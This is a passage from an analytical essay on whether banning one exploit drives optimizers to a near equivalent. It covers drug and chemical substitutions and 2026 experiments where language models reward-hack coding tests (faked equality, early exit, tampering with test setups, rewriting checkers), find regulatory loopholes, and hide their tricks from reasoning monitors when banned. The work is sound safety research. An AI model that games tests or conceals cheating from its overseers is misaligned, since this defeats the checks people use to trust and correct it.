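Governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda. HFCs were the first chemicals in the Protocol that don't deplete ozone, so the legal case had to rest on the wording of its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, which also covers climate changes that affect the ozone layer. Under the Kigali Amendment, countries must cut HFCs by 80% or 85% from their starting levels, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047. By July 2026, 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption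 of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

The delegates at Kigali also considered the possible effects of the next replacement. In many cooling systems, the electricity used over the machine's lifetime causes more emissions than coolant leaks, so a cleaner coolant in a less efficient machine could make warming worse. The delegates asked the treaty's technical panel and its fund to work on energy efficiency but did not make it a binding requirement. The coolants now replacing HFCs include hydrocarbons, ammonia and carbon dioxide. Hydrocarbons are flammable and ammonia is toxic, but engineers know about both dangers and can design for them.

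### Sorting the outcomes

| Banned | Replacement | Harm that prompted the ban | Other harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl's relatives | Nitazenes | Remains | None clearly separate | Equivalent |
| BPA | BPS and BPF | Largely remains | May persist longer in the environment | Equivalent, perhaps with a new harm |
| BPA | Tetramethyl bisphenol F | Low in tests so far | Little known | Possibly harmless |
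| CFCs | HCFCs | Remains, but weaker | Warming | Partly equivalent |
| CFCs | HFCs | Gone | Warming | New harm |

How people respond when they discover a replacement is a rough guide to how they see it. The DEA controlled nitazenes for the same reason it had controlled fentanyl's relatives, so it evidently saw them as the same sort of thing. Governments extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs because HFCs warm the climate, which is a different harm from the ozone depletion the treaty was written to prevent. If people leave a replacement alone, it may be harmless, or they may not have looked yet. HFCs seemed harmless for roughly as long as the world thought only about ozone.

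The table can't show how often each outcome happens, since these cases are famous partly because something went wrong. We have a term, "regrettable substitution", for replacements that turn out badly, but none for uneventful ones such as a switch to a better paint.

### How far this carries over to AI

Traffickers, plastics makers and refrigerant companies searched for the replacements in these cases. Arbital cites businesses that follow only the letter of the law as evidence for its argument, but concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms.

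Some differences make the human cases look worse than a single AI system would. Thousands of people look for gaps in a drug law, and once one seller finds a new drug, others can copy it. The least scrupulous sellers in effect test the ban, and they know what the law is for and evade it on purpose. A single AI system has no rivals doing the same search, and it may never find the gap. But developers who try many versions of a system and keep the highest scorer create a similar competition.

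Other differences make the human cases look milder than the AI case. Plastics makers may have stayed so close to BPA because they already had factories, suppliers and customers. An AI system that mostly writes plans and code can often switch easily to a very different approach, so its replacements needn't be near in form. Regulators also had time, because the harm built up slowly enough for people to measure it and respond. They took a year to correct the mistaken ban of 1985 and 29 years to get from the Montreal Protocol to Kigali. An AI system could go through several replacements before anyone had measured the effects of one.

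The shared-cause condition carries over better than the case histories do, because it concerns the options and not who is searching. Suppose a system is rewarded for clicks and writes false headlines full of insults. If readers click because the headlines mislead them, a ban on one kind of false claim will probably lead the system to another kind. If the insults add nothing to the clicks, a ban on insults should work and barely reduce the system's reward. It is difficult to find out which case applies. Pharmacologists had studied opioid receptors intensively before anyone wrote the fentanyl order, whereas the developers of a trained system often have to guess which feature of its behaviour is earning the reward.

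## What happens when one way of earning reward is banned?

People who set the reward know which behaviour earns it, so they can leave gaps in a test on purpose, train a system until it exploits them, close some of the gaps and watch what it does next. Several teams published experiments of roughly this kind on language models in 2026. In two much older cases, a wargame and a simulation of evolution, an optimizer faced the same situation without anyone planning it.

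### A wargame and a simulated ecosystem

In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat won the US championship of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of one trillion imaginary credits. He had designed his fleet with Eurisko, a program that makes up its own rules of thumb and tests them. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the program ran some 10,000 simulated battles first. Most opponents brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Lenat brought 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In his first battle he lost 50 ships, but his opponent lost 19 out of 20. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

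The organizers then made major changes to the rules and announced the final version only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Lenat won again. Accounts differ on how much his second fleet resembled the first, so it is unclear whether this is an example of a nearest unblocked strategy. Lenat told Johnson that Eurisko's rules of thumb were general enough to apply to new versions of the game, which suggests a fresh search. In some later retellings, the program used much the same strategy as before, which was possible because the new rules let it sink its own ships.

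Lenat (1983) reports that in 1981 his moderately damaged warships swapped places with fuel ships at the rear, and the organizers responded by making swaps slower. Under the new rules, he says, a damaged ship could fire on itself and sink, so that it no longer reduced the fleet's agility. Both moves get a damaged ship out of the front line, so on this account the new move was near the old one in causes and effects, although sinking a ship looks nothing like swapping it. He adds that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. But critics who checked the rulebooks say that ships could fire only on the enemy. Since most of these details come from Lenat himself, the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

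*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes how, in about 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. He had the simulation pause after each mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Eventually, organisms evolved that recognized the test environment, stopped copying there, and started again once they were out. Ofria made the test harder to recognize. Organisms then evolved that sped up at random, so some of them passed the test.

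Both times, the replacement kept what Ofria wanted to prevent and changed only what his test could measure. This required no awareness of the test, because organisms that happened to pass it and copy quickly afterwards left more descendants. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that copied faster than its ancestors in the main environment, so there was no longer a separate test to pass. This account is indirect, since the post paraphrases a blog post that paraphrases a 2018 paper.

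### Closing two gaps out of three

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran a much more controlled experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems and based its reward on a set of tests with three deliberate gaps. They also ran each program on a complete set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, to check whether it worked.

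A program could exploit the gaps in the tests by giving a fake answer that counts as equal to anything, by quitting early, or by tampering with the tests' setup. The model was given only the problem, not a list of the gaps. Earning reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

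Training raised the pass rate on the incomplete tests to 0.86. On the complete tests, the pass rate peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12 as the model abandoned working solutions. Hacks made up a quarter of its programs by about step 164 and were heading for about 65%. At about step 180, when hacks made up 40% of the programs, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. The copies could detect the change only through the rewards they received.

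| Reward after step 180 | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Only faked equality still works | 61% after 60 steps |
| Only tampering with the setup still works | 54% after 60 steps |
| Only quitting early still works | 49% after 60 steps |
| Complete tests | 6% after 20 steps, then 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the original reward | Back up from 3% to 25% in 22 steps |
| Random numbers | 4–7% |

In each of the first three cases, the gap that remained open accounted for 85–91% of all hacks. With two of the three gaps closed, the hack rate was still 49–61%, compared with about 65% when all three were open. The exponential formula predicts something similar, because closing two gaps doesn't change the odds of exploiting the third rather than working honestly, and further training then raises those odds.

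The replacement was near in payoff, because each trick can earn full marks. It was also near in effect, because each trick gives a broken program credit as if it worked, and anyone who objected to one would object to the others. It wasn't near in form, because the three tricks share hardly any code. As for search steps, the model took about 60 to concentrate on the remaining gap, compared with 164 to start hacking regularly. Its ability to explain the remaining trick when asked rose 12–17 steps before its use of that trick did.

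Beigi and colleagues also trained a copy with all three gaps closed. This is the closest match to Yudkowsky's happiness story, because the people have blocked everything they know about and the optimizer has to find something else. To test the model's understanding, they showed it a fixed set of hacks and counted how often it could tell that the program was wrong, predict that weak tests would accept it, and explain why. It did all three for 74% of the hacks at the switch and 73% at the end. The model could still explain the old tricks, but we can't tell from this whether it had found a fourth gap, gone back to honest programs or mostly failed.

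### When honest work pays

When the reward came from the complete tests, the model's best remaining option was to write programs that worked. Hacks fell from 40% to 3%, while programs that passed both sets of tests recovered toward 49%. The replacement was harmless because the model could solve a good share of the problems.

But the tricks came back quickly when the researchers restored the original reward. Hacks reached 25% in 22 steps, more than seven times as fast as the first time. Beigi and colleagues connect this to the model's understanding of the tricks, which had barely changed during the 80 honest steps. A simpler reason may be that a model that still hacks 3% of the time gets rewarded for it at once, and its odds of hacking only have to rise about elevenfold to reach 25%, much less than for a model that has hardly ever hacked. In either case, someone looking only at the hack rate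 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, show that the outcome depends heavily on how much reward a model can earn honestly. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard coding problems, and let them rewrite the function that tested their programs. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Wu and Tang neither told the models to cheat nor forbade it.

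In many of their first attempts, the models replaced the tests with new ones that still checked the answer, and their own programs failed them. After about 10 steps, they mostly stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with lines that checked nothing, and this soon became their dominant strategy. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models.

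Here the first strategy ended because it failed, without anyone banning it. Wu and Tang call the later strategy qualitatively different, and its results certainly were, since the first version almost always failed and the later one almost always succeeded. But a teacher who caught pupils rewriting their own exam would call both the same offence. A ban on rewriting the tests would cover both versions, but a ban on the specific code in the early attempts would miss the one that worked.

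The researchers suspected that the models went back to cheating because honest work earned so little reward. To check, they switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. The researchers also limited how many correct programs could count in each training step, to between 10 and 50 out of 256. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. So when a trick fails, a model can turn to honest work or to a better trick, depending on how well it can do the task.

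On the hard problems, 99.9% of Phi-4-mini's programs and 78.9% of Llama's ended up as hacks. Wu and Tang tried to prevent this with a signal inside the network that tracks shortcut-taking. When they suppressed the signal while the model wrote its answers, the rates were still 72.3% and 53.4%. They suggest, but didn't test, that the parameters were free to "route around the blocked direction", which would be another case of an optimizer avoiding a ban. When they used the signal to reduce the reward instead, the rates fell to 24.9% and 15.1%. Phi-4-mini then solved 12.0% of the test problems, compared with 1.2% without the penalty and 15.2% when it had never been able to rewrite the tests.

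### A penalty that covered every way to cheat

Penalties worked better still in an experiment where the researchers could recognize every form of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which the player combines numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make a target such as 57. The model received the puzzle in one file and the code that checks its answer in another. It could edit both, so it could cheat by changing the checking code to accept any answer or by changing the puzzle into one it could solve.

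They took the model that cheated most, which did so in 96% of its final answers when nothing stopped it, and trained it with a penalty $p$ for cheating. A real solution earned 1 point, a cheat earned $1-p$, and a failure earned nothing. With $p$ at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, cheating fell below 20%, and it fell faster with larger penalties. The share of puzzles the model really solved recovered and kept improving.

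Even the largest penalty left cheating worth 0.25 points more than failing, so the model's best plan was to solve the puzzles it could and cheat on the rest. Another copy, which had never seen an example of cheating, learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles. A model that solved that many and cheated on the others would cheat about 22% of the time, only slightly more than the researchers found.

No equivalent strategy replaced the banned one, because the penalty covered any answer that passed the check without solving the original puzzle. In this environment, the model can only produce such an answer by editing something it shouldn't, and simply comparing the files shows any such edit. There are only two files to watch, so people can cover every kind of cheating with one test, which makes the puzzle closer to tic-tac-toe than to a rich domain.

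The researchers also tried a written ban on modifying the checking code, and a stricter version that also forbade any trick to get around it. Both reduced cheating faster than the penalties did. But the share of puzzles that the model really solved stabilized near 40% with the milder ban and fell to zero with the stricter one. So a ban can also push a model away from the intended work.

The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks it wasn't written for. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the share of passing programs that cheated fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased, and on a set of harder problems it fell from 14% to 3%. On these tasks, the models cheated by copying the answers to visible tests into their programs instead of computing them. The penalty therefore reduced a kind of cheating that people would judge to be near the penalized one, even though it took a different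 form.

### Patches to simulated laws

Coding tests are narrow compared with the rules that people live under. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed the fixes that officials had made to close loopholes people had exploited. Of the 40 invented systems, 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and 20 are versions of the same systems set in fictional worlds such as a magical academy.

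In each system, a language model receives the rules, a role and a list of what earns or loses points, and writes a plan in ordinary English. It doesn't see which actions the simulator recognizes or how they affect the outcome, and nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second language model predicts the plan's outcome and scores it. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the next round's instructions include a new rule against that loophole. A plan that breaks any of the added rules earns nothing, and a plan that obeys them earns extra if it beats the best score so far. The training therefore directly rewards finding a way around the latest rule without breaking it.

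In 10 rounds of six plans each, the trained model found 61.25% of the historical loopholes that officials had later closed. But Liu and colleagues also tried methods that involved no training, and some did nearly as well with the same number of plans.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes, fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, with no new rules | 54% | 44% | 61% |
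| New rules added each round, no training | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Training, with new rules added each round | 61% | 52% | 52% |

The untrained model already found 54% of the real loopholes, many of which it may have read about in news reports and policy documents. Training added about 7 percentage points on these and about 8 on the planted loopholes, but in the fictional worlds it did worse than asking for 60 plans. The 61% figure therefore mostly measures what the model could write before training. But new rules without training gave the lowest figure for real regulations, 43%, so training seems to have helped the model find ways past the patches.

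Liu and colleagues then varied the size of the penalties. In the social media system, for example, a plan earns 1 point per thousand views, loses 10 if the platform removes the content and loses 100 if it suspends the account. They multiplied all such losses by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes found stayed roughly the same. This makes sense if the successful plans avoid the events that trigger the penalties, just as the unnamed opioid avoids a penalty on heroin.

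The KL penalty described earlier, which keeps the model close to its starting point, didn't help either. In the three systems where the researchers tried it, the model found between 67% and 73% of the loopholes, compared with 70% without it. This is what we would expect if the starting model already writes most of these plans. The researchers' most effective defence, making the model's output less random, reduced the figure to 57%.

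### What the patches cost

To see what happens after many patches, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the systems based on real regulations. The model kept finding new loopholes, between 12 in a simulation of basketball salary rules and 65 in one of airline ticket prices. But its scores usually peaked early, at step 0 for airline tickets, step 1 for credit cards and step 12 for drug patents. They peaked at step 36 for basketball and step 50 for government procurement. In the last round, no plans passed in four of the systems, and one in six passed for airline tickets.

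So the patches did reduce the reward the optimizer could earn. This fits the earlier bound on how much reward a ban can remove, since after dozens of patches the closest allowed plan can be far from the one the optimizer originally preferred.

The later plans often kept the same exploit and sounded more compliant, but scored poorly. In the drug patent and credit card systems, the model kept the underlying scheme and changed its description to fit the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the patches, written by a language model, targeted the visible expression of a loophole and left its mechanism alone. The new plans were near the old ones in causes and effects but not in payoff, and people would probably object to them for the same reasons. In Yudkowsky's story, by contrast, each new plan is about as good for the AI as the last.

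In the drug patent system, we can also compare the model's replacement loopholes with history. The first loophole it found let drugmakers get several 30-month delays against the same cheaper copy of a drug, which Congress stopped in 2003. The next ones involved settlements that paid competitors to wait, which the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later ones included switching patients to a slightly changed product. Bills in Congress would restrict this, but no law had done so by 2026. All of these loopholes keep cheaper copies off the market, but by quite different legal means. The model may have learned about these reforms from its training data, and Liu and colleagues describe the match between its order and the historical one as a tendency that won't always hold.

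The study is meant as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage. One language model stands in for society, and another judges whether a plan matches a historical loophole. These substitutes seem reasonably reliable. The judge agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 cases, and the annotators accepted 89.8% of a sample of the simulator's readings of plans. But the simulated regulator only adds rules, while a real one can also investigate, negotiate or prosecute. The study also didn't include the strongest commercial models, though four other openly available models found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes.

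### Which gaps did the experimenters plant?

In most of these experiments, people knew about the alternatives before the optimizer used them. Beigi and colleagues chose three gaps that all let a broken program pass, so any gap they left open would provide an equivalent replacement. Their model had to discover how to use the gaps, and it shifted between them without instructions, which is evidence about search. But the experiment can't show how often the next-best option is equivalent when nobody has arranged the options. Including some alternatives that earn as much reward and that people don't mind would help measure this.

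*Countdown-Code* is partly an exception. The researchers made both files editable, but they didn't choose which one the models would edit or set out to teach cheating. Before the reward training, they fine-tuned their models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the check. About 1.2% were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without being asked. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained on the reward without these examples, but several of the others did when the examples were included.

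The examples may also have influenced how the models cheated. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen them almost always changed the checking code, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had not seen them always changed the target number. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples teach a particular way to cheat, but the two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't establish that. If they are right, which cheat is "nearest" for a model depends on what it has seen before, much as the choice between options with similar rewards depends on the starting probabilities in the exponential formula.

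The loopholes that SocioHack takes from real regulations lie somewhere in between. The researchers didn't invent them, but they knew what to look for, and a plan counts as a rediscovery only if it matches a fix that officials had already made. The plans that match no known fix are the best candidates for something new. After near-duplicates were removed, these made up 12.8% of the trained model's plans for the real regulations, compared with 34.2% for the planted loopholes and 32.6% for the fictional worlds. Some of them may not be workable loopholes. A language model rated the feasibility of the trained model's plans from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.8 for the real regulations, 2.2 for the planted loopholes and 1.9 for the fictional worlds.

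Nobody had planned for Ofria's randomly copying organisms. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the researchers had deliberately given the models access, but the models came up with the tests that check nothing through their own search. In both cases, the optimizer found a better way to do what had just failed.

Even a gap that people plant can go mostly unused if the system isn't capable enough. When Beigi and colleagues repeated their training with models of different sizes, the hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Someone who had tested only the smallest model would have seen little hacking to ban.

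## Do trained models learn the category people meant?

People who ban one strategy usually hope the system will avoid similar ones too. A shop assistant scolded for breaking a white vase understands that breaking a blue one is also wrong. If trained models generalize this way, a few patches could cover many strategies they don't mention, leaving an optimizer fewer gaps to find.

### Patches as examples

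In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a rule against breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, so the owner adds a rule for blue vases, then red, then mauve-turquoise. Armstrong suggests that the robot should instead treat these rules as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first rule takes some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light.

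Armstrong then asks how far this could go. Given examples such as not vacuuming the cat, not using bleach on paintings and not obeying a drunk person's orders, could a system infer that it mustn't imprison small children? He leaves the question open and worries that the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

One commenter thought the vases had never been a problem. If a grandfather yells at a child for breaking a white vase while sweeping the shop, the child doesn't conclude that it's fine to break other things, and a human-level AI wouldn't either. Another commenter's reason was that neural networks tend to fit simple rules before complicated ones, and "no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Someone replied that this helps only when the rule people meant is the simple one. If people give reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be simpler than any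 account of what makes them press it.

The examples alone can't determine which category the owner meant. Suppose the robot could break 1,000 things in the house, and its owner has labelled five of them as forbidden. There are $2^{995}$ ways to sort the other 995 into forbidden and allowed, and all of them fit the labels. To get from five labels to "no vases", a learner must already prefer some groupings to others. The child does, because she has the concept of a vase and knows why shopkeepers dislike breakages.

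Yudkowsky warns about categories that depend on values, such as true happiness. These are even harder to learn, because the labels cover only ordinary cases, which different versions of the category classify the same way.

### Which features come apart?

Armstrong returned to the problem in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. One of his examples is a computer that learns from images of two digits, one above the other. Every training image shows either two zeros, labeled "zero", or two ones, labeled "one". People see two features that could explain the label, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a computer could use any curve of either digit, so hundreds of features fit the labels equally well.

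If the computer is then given unlabelled images in which a zero sits above a one, it can detect that the top and bottom digits sometimes differ, so it matters which one it uses. If the new images instead joined the left half of one digit to the right half of another, the choice between left and right would matter. A learner can therefore find out from unlabelled data which features can vary separately, but not which of them people had in mind. Armstrong's group has published a benchmark in which a system that detects such a difference has to propose several possible interpretations of its reward.

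The same thing happens with the ban on heroin. Suppose every forbidden example involves a drug and also acts directly on the brain's reward circuits. A learner can't tell which feature makes the examples forbidden, and this makes no difference until somebody considers stimulating those circuits with an electrode, which isn't a drug. But a system that has read about electrodes could notice this case in advance and ask people whether the ban covers it. The broad knowledge that gives an optimizer more ways around a ban would also help it list the cases that people need to decide.

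Some concepts extend to new cases in only one sensible way, as when a car in a new colour is still a car. Others can extend in several ways. Armstrong's example is temperature, which split into a quantity in physics and the feeling of warmth. He thinks no theory guarantees that human values will extend well or badly, because they don't come from a single underlying formula that a capable enough learner could recover.

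Armstrong expects a good model of the world to narrow down what an AI might think people want. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding it for videos of happy people. The hypothesis that best fits the training is that they want such videos, and an AI that acted on it might fill the universe with them. But "they want actual people to be happy" is also a fairly simple hypothesis, far simpler than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If people can rule out the videos, the next candidate may be roughly right. Armstrong says he believes this strongly but hasn't proved it.

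### Do capable learners converge on human concepts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a general reason to expect machines to share many human concepts. A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost everything that matters to them from its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth proposes that most of the world works this way, with a small summary of any object capturing everything about it that affects things far away. He therefore expects learners that predict the world well to find roughly the same summaries, and he thinks many human words are names for them.

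If he is right, the robot has a short list of natural categories to consider, such as vases, fragile objects and things on shelves, rather than $2^{995}$ equally plausible ones, and a few well-chosen patches could pick one out. Even a natural summary can fail in some cases, though. Armstrong mentions that the simple gas laws become inaccurate when a gas contains different kinds of atoms.

The argument is about concepts that help with prediction, so it is strongest for things like vases and weakest for categories that depend on what people care about. A learner can still pick up those categories by predicting people. A model trained on human writing can learn that people call the loss of a brain fatal and the loss of a kidney survivable. It would then know the human category, whether or not it acts on that knowledge.

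Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, measured how closely language models' groupings match human ones. Their results bear on Wentworth's hypothesis, though they didn't set out to test it. They digitized three classic sets of ratings from the 1970s, two of them by Rosch, in which people had judged how well 1,049 items fit 34 ordinary categories. A dress, for example, is typical clothing, while a plaster is much less so. They examined more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

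A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Shani and colleagues used a standard program to sort the embeddings into as many groups as people had used, then scored how well the two sets of groups matched, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning identical. The average score was about 0.45 for the embeddings a model assigns to words in isolation and about 0.55 for those from the best layer inside the network. BERT, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

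The models did much worse at telling typical members of a category from unusual ones. The researchers measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, to see whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than less typical birds were. They then correlated this closeness with human ratings of typicality, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. BERT scored 0.38, but most of the models built to generate text, the kind behind today's chatbots, scored below 0.15. Layers that separated the categories best were generally worse at ordering their members.

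Typicality matters for bans because the strategy that replaces a banned one is usually an atypical member of the category people meant. In Rosch's data, the bat, which gets around the fruit farmer's rule about birds, appears as an atypical bird. A learner that can separate birds from furniture but poorly captures how less typical cases relate to typical ones may do well on every example people think of and badly on the ones an optimizer finds.

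Shani and colleagues also conclude that the models compress more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D,$$

where lower is better. $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. For example, if 1,024 items fall into 32 equal groups, it takes 10 bits to name an item and 5 to name one within its group, so the category gives 5 bits. $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and $\beta$, here 1, weighs the two parts. The groups from the models' embeddings scored better than the human categories at every number of groups the researchers tried. But the sorting program looks for tight groups in the model's own embeddings, and $D$ rewards exactly that. Human categories start at a disadvantage, so I would put more weight on the 0.55 and the weak correlations.

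These figures describe how models store single words, and a model may use a category better than its embeddings suggest. The researchers needed access to the embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models such as Claude or GPT-5. The choice of categories also favours the hypothesis, since furniture and fruit are about as natural as categories get, and the study didn't include "cheating" or "deception".

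### How widely training spreads

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can change its behavior far beyond what those examples cover. Betley and colleagues took a model that had already been trained to be safe and fine-tuned it to write insecure code. It then began to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

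Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied what controls how bad behavior spreads beyond the training examples. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Phi-4 on bad examples from a single area, such as insecure code, risky financial advice or poor advice on car maintenance. They asked the models questions from other areas, including 1,414 that ordinary users might ask, and had other language models rate the answers. In most cases, the better a model had learned its narrow examples, the worse it behaved in other areas.

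They also looked for a way to keep the lesson narrow. They trained one model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the learning steps rose and fell during training. No version both learned the advice as well as the others and behaved clearly better elsewhere. This was one model and one dataset, but it fits with earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models learn a general bad tendency more easily than a narrow one. Similarly, a robot taught about white vases may learn "vases" more easily than "white vases", as the commenters expected.

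But a lesson can spread widely without following the category people meant. Zhang and colleagues made two further datasets from chemistry questions on an online forum. One paired each question with its most upvoted answer and the other with its most downvoted. Training on the downvoted answers did more damage, but training on the upvoted ones also made the model behave worse elsewhere. People wouldn't put good chemistry answers in the same category as insecure code, so some of the spread may come from the model losing its earlier safety training, which any new training material can overwrite.

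The damage was also uneven. After fine-tuning, a model might score 73 out of 100 for harmlessness on one question and 99 on another. Zhang and colleagues used a simple statistical method to predict these scores from the model's internal state as it read each question before fine-tuning, and the predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation. So the effect of fine-tuning on a question depends partly on how the model already represented that question, which people don't see when they choose the training examples.

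These experiments taught bad behaviour, whereas a ban tries to remove it, and the effects of teaching and removal may not generalise equally far. There is some evidence that bans generalise too, such as the effect of the *Countdown-Code* penalty on programming tasks. The results on emergent misalignment are more worrying for an incomplete ban, because a model that earns reward through a gap in the ban is in effect being trained on examples of the replacement behaviour, and what it learns may generalise beyond the gap.

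### Knowing a category and obeying it

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested what happens when people tell a model exactly what they mean. They trained four small open models on 1,461 hard programming problems with a grader like the one Beigi and colleagues used, which a program could pass by quitting early, faking equality or tampering with the test reports. Again, a stricter grader that didn't affect the reward checked whether the programs worked.

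The instructions described all three tricks to the model, so it did not have to discover them. The researchers then varied one passage in five ways. They asked the model to use the tricks, told it that passing the grader was its only goal, gave no instruction either way, told it not to use them, or added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

Under all five, the models learned to pass the flawed grader, while almost none of their programs passed the strict one. The two prohibitions delayed and modestly reduced the tricks but didn't stop them.

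The exponential formula suggests why. A written ban can make a trick rarer at the start of training, but it doesn't change the reward, which still favored the trick. If, to use made-up numbers, the ban makes the tricks 100 times rarer and training doubles the odds of using them every 20 steps, the ban's effect is gone after about 133 steps. Hu and colleagues trained for 500. A written ban did much better in *Countdown-Code*, but there the model could learn to solve most of the puzzles honestly. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the problems were so hard that honest work received almost no reward.

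The instructions had a much larger effect on what the models wrote about the tricks. Each model wrote a short passage of reasoning before its program, and a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, checked whether the passage disclosed the trick. The table gives the share of tricks disclosed.

| Instruction about the tricks | Qwen, 14B | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B | Gemma, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please use them | 98% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
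| Passing the grader is the only goal | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| No instruction either way | 2% | 98% | 20% | 100% |
| Do not use them | 1% | 0% | 4% | 89% |
| Only dangerously misaligned AIs use them | 1% | 2% | 59% | 90% |

When the instructions permitted the tricks, the models nearly always mentioned them openly. When the instructions forbade them, three of the four models mostly either used them without saying so or presented them as legitimate. The fourth, Gemma, usually admitted what it was doing even then.

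Nobody rewarded the models for hiding anything. One possible explanation is that a model that has just written "this would be cheating" is more likely to write an honest program, which then fails. Training strengthens whatever reasoning comes before a pass, so under a ban it may remove the sentences that call the plan cheating. Something similar happened to the later plans in SocioHack.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the smaller Qwen model could still identify tricks after training under the strictest wording. On multiple-choice questions, such as whether a program that quits before the tests run is cheating or a sensible precaution, it still classified the tricks as reward hacks, as it had before training. It also answered correctly when asked open questions about someone else's program. But when asked about a program that it was considering itself, it sometimes answered that the trick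 would prevent reward hacking. Training had made this answer more common, especially for quitting early.

So this model had learned the category people meant and could apply it to other programs, but its own behaviour followed the reward. This goes further than what Beigi and colleagues found, because their model could explain its tricks but nobody had told it not to use them. The recognition result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and larger models may differ.

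In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues generated about 49,000 documents set in a world where, among other things, the tricks are misaligned and developers worry about them. The models trained on most of these documents, then on ordinary conversations, and then on the programming problems with instructions that didn't mention cheating. All four began using the tricks. From the documents, the models had learned that the tricks were wrong, but also that they existed and how they worked.

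The researchers then showed programs from two of these models to other models that hadn't gone through the training, as examples of a team's past work. Some much stronger models copied the tricks. With ten examples that tampered with the test reports, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85% of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. When the examples quit early instead, the rates for Opus 4.7 and Gemini fell to 19% and 15%. Hu and colleagues think the tampering spread more because a file of test settings looks like an ordinary part of a programming project. Both tricks cheat the tests, so a model that went by the category of cheating would have treated them alike.

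Fewer tricks got through when the coding model or a separate model checked the program, although separate checkers also rejected some programs that contained no tricks. A category can have more effect when the model's task is to apply it than when it is one line in the instructions for another task.

### Plans that a learned ban does not recognize

The models in these experiments were small and were openly rewarded for cheating. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, argues that a learned ban could fail even in a capable system that has come to avoid deceptive thoughts.

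He tells a deliberately fanciful story about an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it until any thought that looks like planning to deceive them shuts down. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. This is because people read them before approving them, but the AI can't pursue that thought, since thinking about how to avoid review is a step towards deception. It notices only that the delays depend on length, novelty and something to do with the operators, and then its reasoning stalls.

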